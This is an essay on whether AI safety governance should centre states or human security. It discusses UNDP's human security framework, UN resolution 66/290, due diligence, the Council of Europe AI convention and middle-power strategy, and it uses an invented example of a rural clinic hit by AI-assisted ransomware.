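# Whether AI safety governance should centre states or human security

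## What it means to centre states or people

AI safety governance consists of the laws, international agreements, public institutions and company practices meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Governments do much of the visible work, such as writing laws, hosting summits and funding the bodies that test new models. Some people think governments should have this role because they can compel companies to act and almost nobody else can. Others object that governance organised around governments will serve governments' concerns and neglect the people who bear the harm, such as hospital patients or dissidents. A third group would place the first duties on the companies that build the systems.

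Since the early 1990s, before the debate reached AI, diplomats and scholars have argued over whether security policy exists to preserve the state or to keep people safe. The second position, known as human security, holds that the purpose of security policy is to protect people's safety, livelihood and dignity rather than the survival of the state.

### Three questions in one complaint

Critics of AI governance often call it "state-centred". The complaint is ambiguous, because it can be an answer to any of three questions.

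| Question | Term | Some possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what does governance protect? | Referent object | A state, individual people, humanity as a whole |
| Who owes the protection, and has to answer for failing to give it? | Duty-bearer | Governments, AI companies, international organisations |
| Through which institutions does the protection run? | Channel | Treaties, regulators, courts, testing bodies, a company's own safeguards |

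The choice of referent object (whom or what to secure) matters because calling something a "security" issue gives it priority for money and attention. Gasper (2020) calls security "a prioritising term, rather than an entity in itself". If a policy exists to secure the state, an attack on a defence ministry outranks an attack on a village pharmacy, even if the pharmacy's customers suffer more.

Who is protected, who owes the duty and who enforces it are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. In car safety law, the referent object is people, including drivers and pedestrians. The duty-bearer is the manufacturer, which owes them brakes that work. The channel is the state, through an agency that checks compliance and can order a recall. In conventional national defence, the state fills all three roles.

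The position that causes the most trouble in the AI debate holds that human beings are the only thing worth protecting, that governments owe them this protection, and that treaties and national law are the way to deliver it. An advocate of human security agrees with this position about the referent object. They may still disagree about duty-bearers or channels, for example because the government in question is incompetent or is itself the danger, but that disagreement calls for different evidence than one about the referent object.

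The questions are logically separate, but perhaps harder to separate in practice. An agency with a mandate to find threats to the state will probably keep finding them, even if its founding law is written in terms of protecting people. Whether this happens with AI is an empirical question.

### What human security means

The *Human Development Report 1994* popularised the phrase "human security". A team at the United Nations Development Programme wrote it under the economist Mahbub ul Haq, just after the cold war ended. The team argued that governments had for too long understood security as defending territory, pursuing national interests abroad or avoiding nuclear war, while most people's insecurity came from daily life, such as whether they would have enough to eat, keep their jobs or be tortured by the police.

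UNDP defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions in the patterns of daily life". Two older phrases, freedom from fear and freedom from want, express a similar idea. UNDP traced them to the founding of the United Nations in 1945, when the US secretary of state told his government that peace had to be won on both a security front and an economic and social front. UNDP believed the UN had since attended to freedom from fear but neglected freedom from want.

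The team sorted the threats into seven areas:

- Economic security: an assured basic income, from work or, in the last resort, from public support.
- Food security: physical and economic access to basic food. Supply alone does not guarantee it. In the Bengal famine of 1943 two to three million people died although there was more grain per head than in 1941.
- Health security: protection from disease, and access to care.
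- Environmental security: clean water and air, usable land, and protection from disasters.
- Personal security: freedom from physical violence, whether it comes from a state, an ethnic group, a criminal or a member of the household.
- Community security: the safety of the groups from which people draw identity and support, including safety from ethnic attack.
- Political security: life in a society that honours basic human rights.

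The pre-publication text *What Is Human Security* records that some specialists doubt the list's value for policy analysis because it is so broad. UNDP did limit the concept, though, by separating human security from human development. It defined development as widening people's choices, and security as being able to exercise those choices safely and with some confidence that they will still exist tomorrow.

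UNDP's idea of human security broke with the defence of territory less than the slogan "people, not territory" suggests. UNDP asked governments to replace an "exclusive stress" on territorial security with a "much greater stress" on people's security, which leaves territory on the agenda. It also asked them to seek security through development instead of armaments. UNDP placed primary responsibility for preventing a crisis on the country concerned, and often on its people. In Somalia, which then had no central government, it said local communities were doing more than the authorities may ever have done. But torture by the state comes first in UNDP's list of threats to personal security, so the government appeared from the beginning as both a protector and a threat.

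In *Human Security*, an overview for a Canadian peacekeeping centre, Dorn distinguishes between who is protected and who protects them. The focus becomes the welfare of people everywhere. Dorn still considers armies and police forces necessary, but he adds development agencies and civil society as providers of security.

### What the General Assembly agreed in 2012

At a summit in 2005, heads of state and government promised to discuss and define human security in the UN General Assembly. They did so seven years later, on 10 September 2012, when the Assembly adopted resolution 66/290, *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security*, without a vote.

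The wording favours governments throughout. Human security is "an approach to assist Member States" in dealing with widespread threats to their people. Governments "retain the primary role and responsibility" for the survival, livelihood and dignity of "their citizens". The role of other countries and international bodies is to support governments "upon their request". The approach involves no force or coercion, creates no new legal obligations for states, and "does not replace State security".

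Much of this was meant to reassure governments that feared human security would be used to justify outside intervention, as the responsibility to protect might be. That principle holds states responsible for shielding populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. UN News (2012) reported that Jordan's representative, who introduced the text for its sponsors, stressed that the two ideas were distinct. Even so, several speakers remained cautious about human security, according to the United Nations summary of the debate.

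Because the resolution needed the assent of the world's governments, it was never likely to demote them. It is therefore good evidence of what states will accept under the name of human security, but weak evidence of who should owe what to whom. It does show that human security is compatible with a leading role for the state, since the member states took people as the referent object and made governments both the main duty-bearers and the main channel. The UN Secretary-General's *Follow-up to General Assembly resolution 64/291 on human security* (2012), which prepared the ground for the resolution, described human security and state security as "mutually dependent and complementary".

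In his passage on who is responsible, the Secretary-General wrote that governments must look after their "populations", though he used "citizens" in his introduction. The Assembly chose "citizens" in its resolution, which also declares that "all individuals" are entitled to freedom from fear and from want. Read literally, each government's primary duty is only to its own nationals, so the resolution doesn't clearly name a government from which a refugee or a migrant worker can claim that entitlement.

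### Companies, institutes and regulators

The Assembly listed governments, international and regional organisations, and civil society as the partners whose cooperation human security requires. It did not list companies, which is a large omission for AI because private firms build most of the systems.

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, summarise a medical file or answer a legal question without being built specifically for any of those tasks. There are few frontier developers, and most countries have none.

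An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. It usually has no power to regulate, so it often needs the company's agreement to see a model before release. Such access is arranged through a developer-state agreement, which is a negotiated, usually voluntary deal between an AI company and a government on testing, information or safeguards.

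A national regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. For example, some data-protection authorities can fine companies for misusing personal records.

Three more terms come from the study of disasters. The hazard is the damaging event, such as a flood or a cyberattack. Exposure refers to the people or systems in its path, and vulnerability to how badly they suffer from it. UNDP's figures for 1967 to 1991 show why counting hazards alone would misdirect help. The Americas had 22% of the world's disaster incidents and 6% of the resulting deaths, while Africa had 15% of the incidents and 60% of the deaths. Some of that gap may come from the type of hazard, since droughts killed more people than any other kind of natural disaster. But UNDP also pointed to poverty. Poor people often live on unstable hillsides and in unsafe buildings, and poor countries have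 fewer resources to cope afterwards.

### A clinic goes offline

In an invented case, a rural clinic serves 30,000 people in a country with no frontier AI developer. A criminal group in a second country uses an AI model, made by a company in a third, to find a flaw in the clinic's records software and write part of the code that locks it. The clinic is down for nine days. Nurses cannot check allergies or doses, a batch of vaccine spoils, and several patients with diabetes, including a refugee who is not a citizen of the country, go without insulin.

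The first choice is the referent object, which is whatever a policy is meant to protect. If that is the clinic's state, the attack might barely matter, since it touched no territory, ministry or military system. If it is the company's home state, the attack matters only as a warning of what somebody could do to hospitals there. If it is the survival of humanity, the attack is mostly evidence of how capable the models have become. The missed insulin counts as the harm itself only when the referent object is people. In UNDP's terms, it is a failure of health security, and also of economic security for any patient who loses wages travelling to the next hospital.

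It is harder to say who had the duty of protection. The criminals are to blame, but nobody was relying on them for protection. The clinic's own government could have paid for backups and a technician, and resolution 66/290 gives it the primary responsibility, at least towards its citizens. However, it had no say in how a foreign company built or released the model. The company's home government did have some control over that. Under international law, a state has a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm by actors it can control, though lawyers can dispute what that requires here, and resolution 66/290 adds nothing to this duty. The company was closest to the event, and could perhaps have trained the model to refuse the request, or noticed the account and closed it. Its share of responsibility also depends on how much the model contributed, and is small if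 the group could have written the same code unaided in an afternoon.

Even if everyone agreed that the patients are what matters and that the company owed them protection, that would leave open which channel to use. The regulator in the clinic's country could demand an explanation, if the company has enough presence there to care. The regulator in the company's home country has more leverage but answers to different voters. An institute may have measured the model's hacking ability before release and told the company the results, under an agreement that doesn't include the clinic's country. The company could ban the account the same day without asking anyone. None of these routes by itself gets the patients a correction, compensation, an apology or an end to the practice. For compensation they would probably need to go to court, and the refugee would need a court that would hear her case.

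There are three main positions on what AI safety governance should centre. Some people treat states as the main duty-bearers. They argue that governments must answer for protecting people from AI because only governments can make binding law, enforce it and negotiate with one another. Others start from human security. They argue that governance should begin with the people most likely to be hurt and least able to recover, and that focusing on governments draws attention away from them. A third group puts developers first. They argue that the company that trains and releases a model knows most about it and controls it most directly, so it owes the first duty of care, which governments should enforce.

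## The case for states as the main duty-bearers

People who want governments to carry the main duty for AI safety argue that human rights law already gives the duty to states, that governments have powers nobody else has, and that people can hold their own government to account far more easily than a foreign company.

### What human rights law requires

Under international human rights law, states must respect, protect and fulfil rights. A state respects a right by not violating it, so a welfare ministry must not run a fraud-detection model that singles out an ethnic minority. It protects the right by stopping others, including private companies, from violating it. It fulfils the right by taking positive steps to let people enjoy it in practice, such as funding clinics or enough judges to hear complaints. The Council of Europe (2024) applied these duties to AI in its explanatory report on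 a new treaty, and wrote that governments have "the primary responsibility to ensure respect for human rights and to provide redress".

For AI, states' duty to protect matters most, since companies build most of the systems. Companies have their own responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but these are not legally binding, unlike states' obligations under the human rights treaties they join.

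A state does not break this duty every time a company on its territory hurts someone. No government could prevent all such harm, and courts do not expect it to. The standard is due diligence, which a lawyer can work through in steps:

- Foreseeability: did the state know about the risk, or should it have known? A government cannot excuse itself by declining to look.
- Capacity: did the state have some means of preventing or reducing the harm, such as legal power over the company or technical staff who could examine the product?
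- Reasonable measures: which of those means was it fair to expect the state to use, given their cost and other people's legitimate interests?

A state that fails to prevent a harm it could foresee and stop has not necessarily breached its duty. Suppose only a ban on AI tools that find software flaws would have stopped an attack. A government may reasonably decline to impose the ban, because hospital technicians use such tools to find flaws before criminals do.

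The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about duties between states in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

In the invented case of the rural clinic that lost its records for nine days, the test gives different results for the AI company's home country and the clinic's country.

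| Step | State that hosts the developer | State that hosts no frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | A government institute may have measured the model's hacking ability, and the law can require the company to report what it found | Attacks on hospitals are foreseeable in general, though the abilities of a particular new model may not be |
| Capacity | Can order tests and changes before release, and can penalise the company | Has little hold over the model, but has authority over hospitals, public purchasing, police and emergency supplies |
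| Reasonable measures | Testing for dangerous abilities, and a duty on companies to report serious misuse | Offline copies of patient records, a telephone line for reporting attacks, a reserve of insulin |

The clinic's government could be in breach of its duty even though it had no say over the model. An offline copy of allergies and doses costs little, and a government that knew hospitals were targets would struggle to argue that keeping one was an unreasonable burden. The country where the criminals live also has a duty, mainly to investigate and prosecute them.

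The duty of the company's home government is less clear. It could foresee the harm and had the most power to prevent it, but under human rights treaties a state generally owes duties to people within its own jurisdiction, and the patients live elsewhere. Some lawyers would argue that the government's control over the company extends its duty to the company's victims abroad. Others would rely on a duty that one state owes to another, as in the Corfu Channel case. The patients would then depend on their own government to bring the claim, and it might prefer not to quarrel with a powerful trading partner.

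### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, and governments could sign it from that September. Eleven non-members, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, took part in negotiating it.

Governments that join the Council of Europe's convention on AI must make sure that activities from an AI system's design to its retirement are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council, the convention creates no new human rights and aims to help states carry out obligations they already have. The legal argument therefore doesn't depend on the convention, because states would have the duty to protect even if it never came into force.

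The Council of Europe's AI convention binds states and the EU but no company directly. Article 3 requires governments to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a firm that screens benefit claims for a ministry. For other private actors, such as a developer selling a chatbot to the public, governments need only "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose.

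A government that joins the Council of Europe's AI convention can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take other suitable measures, and it must declare which it has chosen. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* describes this arrangement as combining European and American priorities. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the full set of obligations to private actors. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act to private actors that market, make available or use AI systems in the EU. This leaves out a European company that supplies a model only to users elsewhere.

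The "other measures" that the convention allows can be weak. A government must do more than acknowledge a risk, but the Council of Europe accepts administrative and even voluntary measures, so an industry code of conduct could perhaps meet the obligation. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

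The negotiators' published drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 covered public and private actors alike, and gave people specific rights, including human review and the right to know that they were dealing with an AI system. Both features had gone by July 2023. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot say which governments wanted the change. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the final draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention to achieve less because it exempts most private-sector activity. That seems right for countries that choose Ukraine's option, but too pessimistic for those that choose Norway's.

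The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026 Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. The United States and the United Kingdom, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have signed but not ratified the convention, and China has not signed it.

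The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", explains that the convention has the form of binding law but for now works mostly as a signal. A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting human rights and takes on little immediate work. Signing still has some legal effect, because under the law of treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

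Some of the delay is ordinary parliamentary procedure. Portfolio also suggests that governments are wary of the conference of parties that would start work once the convention took effect. The conference could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the text and monitor compliance, which might over time limit governments' freedom in a field they regard as industrial and security policy. The EU found ratification easier because it already had the AI Act. So far, the convention is good evidence that many governments accept in principle a duty to protect people from AI, but not that they will fulfil it quickly.

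### Powers that only governments have

A journalist or an outside auditor can examine what an AI company chooses to show them, but a government can demand the rest. It can also send inspectors, fine the company, prosecute its managers and tax its profits. Only governments, and bodies such as the EU that governments have authorised, can make treaties. Private parties can sometimes force a company to hand over documents, but only through a court, which is a state institution. So even people who think developers should bear the primary duty need a government to enforce it.

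The EU's AI Act shows the range of these powers. According to Portfolio, companies that operate in the EU or sell into its market must meet requirements on documentation, risk management, transparency, data quality and internal governance. A hospital that buys AI software could ask for the same things in a contract, but a small rural clinic would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

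A state's capacity to protect people does not by itself oblige it to do so. The obligation arises because the state reserves the use of force for itself and forbids people some ways of protecting themselves. The clinic may not break into the gang's servers to get its files back, and its patients may not seize the company's computers. Political philosophers have long made this argument about ordinary crime, and it seems to apply fairly well to AI.

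The capacity argument makes it hard to imagine an arrangement that works without states, but it doesn't establish that governments should carry more of the duty than companies. A developer can change a safeguard within hours without waiting for a law, which no ministry can do. The argument therefore supports protecting people through states more strongly than it supports giving states the main duty.

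### Whom people can vote out

If the clinic's patients think their government neglected hospital security, they can petition the health minister, sue the ministry where the law allows it, and vote against the government at the next election. They have no such power over the company, because they are neither shareholders who can vote nor customers who can leave. They didn't choose the model, and most have probably never heard of it.

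According to the Council of Europe, democracy rests partly on the assumption that people can affect decisions made on their behalf. AI developers make some of these decisions, such as how much a model will help a stranger with hacking. Supporters of the state-centred position want voters to be able to influence those decisions, and they think this is possible only if a government is answerable for the outcome.

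This accountability is often weak in practice. Elections cover hundreds of issues, and few people will choose a party for its policy on offline backups. The refugee at the clinic can't vote, though a court might hear her. In a dictatorship nobody can vote the government out, and suing it may be dangerous. The argument is therefore strongest for citizens of functioning democracies, who are probably not the people at greatest risk.

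The accountability argument is also hard to reconcile with the capacity argument. The government with the most power over the model is the one in the company's home country, which answers to its own voters, while the government that answers to the patients has very little power over it. An advocate who says "the state" owes the duty has to say which state, and the two arguments support different answers.

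### The appeal to national interest

Some advocates make a political case for working through national governments, with less emphasis on rights. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, addresses the funders, researchers and policy groups that worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The middle powers in the title are countries, many of them in Europe, that have some international influence but do not lead AI development as the United States and China do. Leicht's approach is state-centred in that he thinks advocates should work through national governments and win them over by appealing to national interests.

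According to Leicht, safety advocates have mostly treated middle powers as a way to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. They promoted safety regulation in the EU and the UK, lobbied governments to press Washington and Beijing, and sought signatures for international treaties. He thinks this approach was unlikely to work and is now hopeless. He grants that the AI Act's code of practice is an effective way to implement the Act's safety rules for general-purpose models, but he expects developers to enlist the US administration against any rule that becomes a real burden. He also sees no way for the UN to act on an issue if a major power objects.

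The advocacy groups Conjecture and ControlAI proposed that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht thinks the groups are honest about what outside pressure would require, but that their plan could not win support, partly because each participating country would gain so much by defecting.

He also thinks the lever strategy does damage. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety measures as European imports. In the middle powers, a movement that asks a government to spend scarce bargaining power for the good of the world loses its hearing on everything else. He would have advocates help these governments with problems they can do something about:

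- Misuse: criminals may find rich populations with unprepared governments an attractive target. A government that cannot regulate the models has good reason to pay for defences instead, and European rearmament offers an opening for such projects.
- Loss of income: a country that hosts the leading AI companies can tax them and redistribute the money. If AI displaces workers in a middle power, the revenue flows to American companies that its government can't easily tax.
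- Conflict: a country may attack because it believes it has a temporary lead, or because it thinks its chance to compete is slipping away. Others might use their position in the semiconductor supply chain to halt AI development, at ruinous cost to themselves.

The point about income qualifies the capacity argument. Only states can tax, but perhaps only one or two of them can tax the profits that matter most here.

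Leicht's claim that middle powers have lost their appetite for global projects looks weaker after events in late 2026. In November the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate a global agreement on AI safety, and the French and Estonian ministers also supported international work. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a report by Politico, adds that Hungary had proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories that build advanced models. Such calls are easy for governments to make, though, and none of them addresses Leicht's main doubt, which is whether the US government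 would listen.

Analysts also disagree about what a middle power's national interest requires. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht goes further, saying that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, suggests that middle powers should keep as much economic and military weight as they can and use it to secure a guarantee that American or Chinese superintelligence will refuse to help disempower them.

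A country with its own frontier developer would take on the legal duties of a host state, including the duty to test the models it releases to the rest of the world. It would also have a commercial reason to regulate the developer leniently.

### National safeguards as a last line of defence

Supporters of a related argument describe national safeguards as the final line of defence for the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live. Governments may never reach international agreements, or powerful ones may dilute them or withdraw. A company may weaken its own safeguards, or somebody may bypass them. If all of these protections fail, a country has to rely on what it has built for itself, such as security standards for hospitals, a data-protection law or police who can investigate online fraud.

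Supporters add that few organisations work on AI policy in these countries, so a modest effort might change a national law, whereas in Brussels or Washington it would make little difference among hundreds of others. Countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia have led international coordination before, and if they had their own safety rules, they could argue for them abroad. Rules written locally could also deal with local dangers. A law copied from Europe might not cover foreign companies that extract a country's data and return little to it, or might depend on courts and inspectors that the country doesn't have.

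Data on cyberattacks offer some indirect support for the idea that defences matter where the harm occurs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by the EU's cybersecurity agency of 11,079 incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, of which only 322, about 3%, affected several member states. The count covers cyberattacks in general, in a rich region, and an attack on one country can easily start in another. Still, the damage usually seems to fall within a single jurisdiction, where a national government could have prepared for it.

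Leicht's advice only partly fits these countries, because it assumes a government that Washington and the AI companies already have to take into account. Nigeria has more than 200 million people and a successful financial technology industry, but very little say in important decisions about AI. Before it can bargain over its interests, it has to gain a place in the negotiations. The appeal to national interest may still work well there. A minister who finds talk of human extinction remote may respond quickly to the prospect that Nigerian work and data will enrich San Francisco while Nigerians lose their jobs.

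Fragile institutions complicate the argument because they are a reason to want national safeguards but may also leave those safeguards unenforced. The safeguards should also protect people from government surveillance, which the government writing the rules may itself be carrying out.

### When a state cannot perform its duty

The most serious problem with putting states first is that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. The clinic's government was not party to the agreement under which the model was tested abroad, so it did not know what the model could do. It has no practical jurisdiction over a company with no office, staff or assets in the country, and no leverage, since the company would hardly notice losing such a small market. Making this government the main duty-bearer would identify whom to blame but would not protect anyone.

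People who favour action by governments concede that a government acting alone struggles to regulate AI. GPPi (2026), a policy institute that sees promise in the Council of Europe convention, finds that AI consistently develops faster than national governments can regulate it, and warns that national approaches alone could leave people unevenly protected. Zeng and colleagues, who wrote for the China-based World Internet Conference and favour a system centred on the UN, observe that a single country or region struggles to constrain AI with its own rules, although AI affects every country. Leicht doubts that even the EU could enforce its rules on a frontier developer against American opposition. If he is right, the clinic's government could not do so alone.

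Defenders of the state's duty reply that incapacity changes what a duty requires but does not transfer it to someone else. A health ministry that can't contain an epidemic is still responsible for its population, and must do what it can and ask for help with the rest. Due diligence already works this way, because it takes a state's capacity into account. The clinic's government owes the patients the offline records it can afford, but not an inspection of a foreign laboratory. The General Assembly's 2012 resolution on human security similarly leaves the primary responsibility with each government and says other countries should support it on request.

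The help would have to match what a government lacks. Where it lacks knowledge, others can share theirs. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), ministers planned to explore closer work between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, its Norwegian counterpart for this purpose. The two would share methods for testing AI systems and knowledge of the abilities and risks of advanced models. Where governments lack money or staff, there is at least a UN framework. Zeng and colleagues list a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to pay for it, and a method from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, for assessing a country's readiness.

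Countries cannot easily lend each other leverage over AI companies, but they can pool it. The EU's member states have done this with the AI Act. A company might ignore one small country's law, but it has more reason to comply if it could otherwise lose the whole EU market. Calls for a global agreement rest on the same logic, though a pact without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose companies are most important to cover.

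This reply seems right about the principle, but there has been little assistance so far. The British and Norwegian ministers committed only to exploring cooperation, and Norway is a rich ally that would have had other ways to learn. The UN's financing options are voluntary. A country with no money and no valuable alliance can ask for test results, but the institute that holds them may have promised the company to keep them confidential, and the 2012 resolution creates no legal obligation to answer. If a state can meet its duty only with help from others, the duty does little for the clinic's patients until somebody is obliged to help.

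The reply also goes too far if it means that only states can owe the protection. It is a good reason to hold a weak government to its duty, but not to exempt anyone else. Two parties can owe the same person protection. If a driver crashes because her brakes failed on an unlit bend, she may have a claim against both the carmaker and the highway authority, and neither can escape liability merely by blaming the other.

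## The case for starting from human security

Somebody has to decide which dangers from AI deserve attention first, whether governments, companies or both owe people protection. People who start from human security think officials will choose badly if they treat the state as the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected. Most of them still expect governments to do much of the protecting.

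### The argument step by step

The argument usually appears in fragments. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Security is valuable for people's sake. A secure state matters because of what it does for the people living in it.
2. The worst threats to people often differ from the worst threats to states.
3. Officials mostly find the kinds of threat that their institution exists to find.
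4. Therefore, AI governance that starts from the security of the state will miss harms that matter.

The premise about value is a moral claim. An advocate of human security told the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory that "it's the safety of individuals that is the end purpose of security". Few people reject this outright, though some would say that a nation that lost its independence had lost something even if every citizen stayed as safe and rich as before. Accepting the premise doesn't commit a government to much. The collapse of a state is one of the worst things that can happen to its people, so a defence minister could agree that only people matter and still put defence first.

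The premises about threats and officials are empirical. On threats, *Human Security Now* (2003) gives figures that are now old. The report, by an international panel that the Japanese government initiated called the Commission on Human Security, put deaths from violence at more than 800,000 a year, and preventable deaths from accidents and illness at more than 22 million in 2001. Armies could not have prevented most of these deaths.

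Threats to states and threats to people overlap more with AI. An attack on a hospital network can kill patients and also alarm a defence ministry. The theft of a frontier model would alarm the ministry too, though it might hurt nobody for years. A welfare agency's faulty software can ruin a family without threatening any state. The case for starting from human security depends on harms like the family's being common or severe, and its advocates need data to show that they are.

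The premise that officials find only what their institution exists to find is harder to test. Ideally a researcher would give the same AI system to a security agency and a consumer regulator and compare what they reported. The premise is plausible because budgets, staff and secrecy rules follow from an institution's mandate. But some state institutions, such as health ministries and labour inspectorates, have mandates that concern people. The argument therefore applies mainly where security agencies lead on AI, or where the other agencies have too little money or power to act on what they find.

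Even if governance that starts from the state misses serious harms, it does not follow that governance should start from individuals, because that approach might miss others. An official who counted only harms that had already happened would overlook a model that could help someone design a pathogen but had not yet done so. Advocates reply that human security includes prevention, and the Commission on Human Security did ask for protection that is "preventive not reactive". That answers the objection in principle, provided officials also work on dangers that have no victims yet.

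### From Haq to the Commission on Human Security

Mahbub ul Haq's team at UNDP made the phrase "human security" popular in its 1994 report, but *Contesting Sovereignty* credits Jorge Nef, a scholar of international relations, as one of the first to use it, at the end of the 1980s. Haq's seven areas of security gave governments a broad agenda but no test of which problems were serious enough to include.

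The Commission on Human Security, chaired by former UN refugee chief Sadako Ogata and the economist Amartya Sen, defined the aim of human security as protecting "the vital core of all human lives" in ways that also increase people's freedom and fulfilment. The vital core is a set of elementary rights and freedoms. Human security covers threats to this core that are critical (severe) and pervasive (widespread). Unlike Haq's team, the Commission refused to draw up a list, because people in different societies disagree about what is vital.

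Like Haq's team, the Commission saw the state as both a protector and a possible threat, and wanted to add to state security without replacing it. Its main additions were a wider range of threats and actors, and an emphasis on empowerment, meaning people's ability to act on their own behalf.

A policy that empowers people differs from one that protects them. At the invented clinic that lost its records to a cyberattack, a ministry protects the patients by paying for an offline backup. It empowers them by giving each patient a card listing their allergies and doses, and by training the nurses to run the clinic on paper. The patients can use the cards even if the ministry forgets to renew the backup contract.

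The Commission also argued for looking at individuals as well as groups, because an ethnic group or a household may discriminate against its own members. Averages can similarly hide harm done by AI. A benefits system might make mistakes about 2% of claimants overall but 20% of those with foreign names, and an official who saw only the average would probably think the system worked well.

### What UNDP added in 2022

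UNDP returned to the subject in *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* (2022). The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has become a main cause of change to the planet. UNDP began by noting that before the Covid-19 pandemic, people were on average living longer, healthier and richer lives than ever, yet an estimated six in seven felt insecure. Even in the most developed countries, fewer than a quarter of people felt secure.

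UNDP concluded that measures of wellbeing were missing something, and that human security could help to identify it. The survey results support this only partly, since people can feel less safe without being in more danger. They are good evidence that prosperity does not make people feel safe, but weaker evidence that governments are overlooking real threats.

To protection and empowerment UNDP added solidarity, on the grounds that people in different countries now depend on one another's choices. It named digital technology as one of four threats that had taken new forms, alongside violent conflict, inequality between groups and the strain on healthcare systems. It divided the digital threats into four:

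- cyberattacks and the unintended consequences of technology;
- harm to people on social media;
- decisions that rest on AI, including the use of facial recognition, which UNDP called "dangerous and largely unregulated";
- unequal access to innovation, such as Covid-19 vaccine patents that a few countries mostly hold.

A defence ministry would recognise the cyberattacks as a security threat, but probably not the patents. UNDP also discussed military uses of AI and asked who would be accountable for the use of force if autonomous weapons reduced human involvement in war. It pointed out that because most countries lack rules for social media, companies with great economic power largely decide what counts as acceptable behaviour there. It also said that researchers had not yet fully established that online hate causes violence offline.

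UNDP's work shows which kinds of AI harm a human-security approach identifies, but it predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it is little help in judging how well the approach works for frontier models.

A later UNDP note, *Human Security in the Digital Context* (2025), discusses the people whom digital systems serve badly. Lenders, employers and landlords use automated systems that turn poor people away because of a postcode or credit history. Surveillance systems can follow migrants through their mobile payments and transit cards. Many developing countries lack the regulators to deal with these problems, and their governments have signed opaque contracts that tie them to foreign suppliers.

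UNDP proposed open-source software as part of the answer, because anyone may inspect, use, modify and share it. One example, OpenMRS, supports the medical records of more than 22 million patients in over 80 countries. If the clinic used it, a local technician could look for the flaw before a criminal did, or fix it without waiting for the supplier.

Agreeing on human security as the goal leaves much of AI policy undecided. For example, two people who both care only about a local hospital's patients could disagree about whether companies should release powerful AI models openly. The hospital could adapt an open model to its own language, but a gang could remove the model's safeguards.

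### Who makes the argument about AI

Few people who make this argument about AI call it human security, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) does. In June 2026, it launched a forum for researchers and practitioners with the United Nations Trust Fund for Human Security (SIPRI, 2026). The fourth session, on 20 October, was about AI. Participants discussed how human security could inform rules for AI and how AI could serve development, and heard about a guide to help humanitarian organisations write their own AI guidelines. So far, the forum has been a place to exchange experience and has not produced a plan for governing frontier developers.

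Others use the phrase "human security" mainly when discussing AI as a tool. IEAI's *AI for Human Security* (2024), from an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, covers uses such as preventing and documenting mass atrocities, and the ethical risks of those uses. Ryan's *Democracy in the Digital Age*, a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, is closer to the governance argument. It treats opaque algorithms that decide on public benefits or jobs as a danger to human security because they can take away people's power to choose.

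Human rights are a more common starting point. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) ask who gets to define AI risk. They observe that every list of AI risks reflects its writers' purposes. AI companies need lists that help them run their business and satisfy regulators. Their vocabulary of "safeguards" and "mitigations" favours technical solutions and leaves less room for questions about what a company owes to people it has harmed. Because companies publish these lists widely, everyone else can come to adopt their idea of risk.

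This applies the premise about officials to engineers. If Domino and Weedon are right, moving responsibility from governments to AI companies would not solve the problem and might only replace one blind spot with another.

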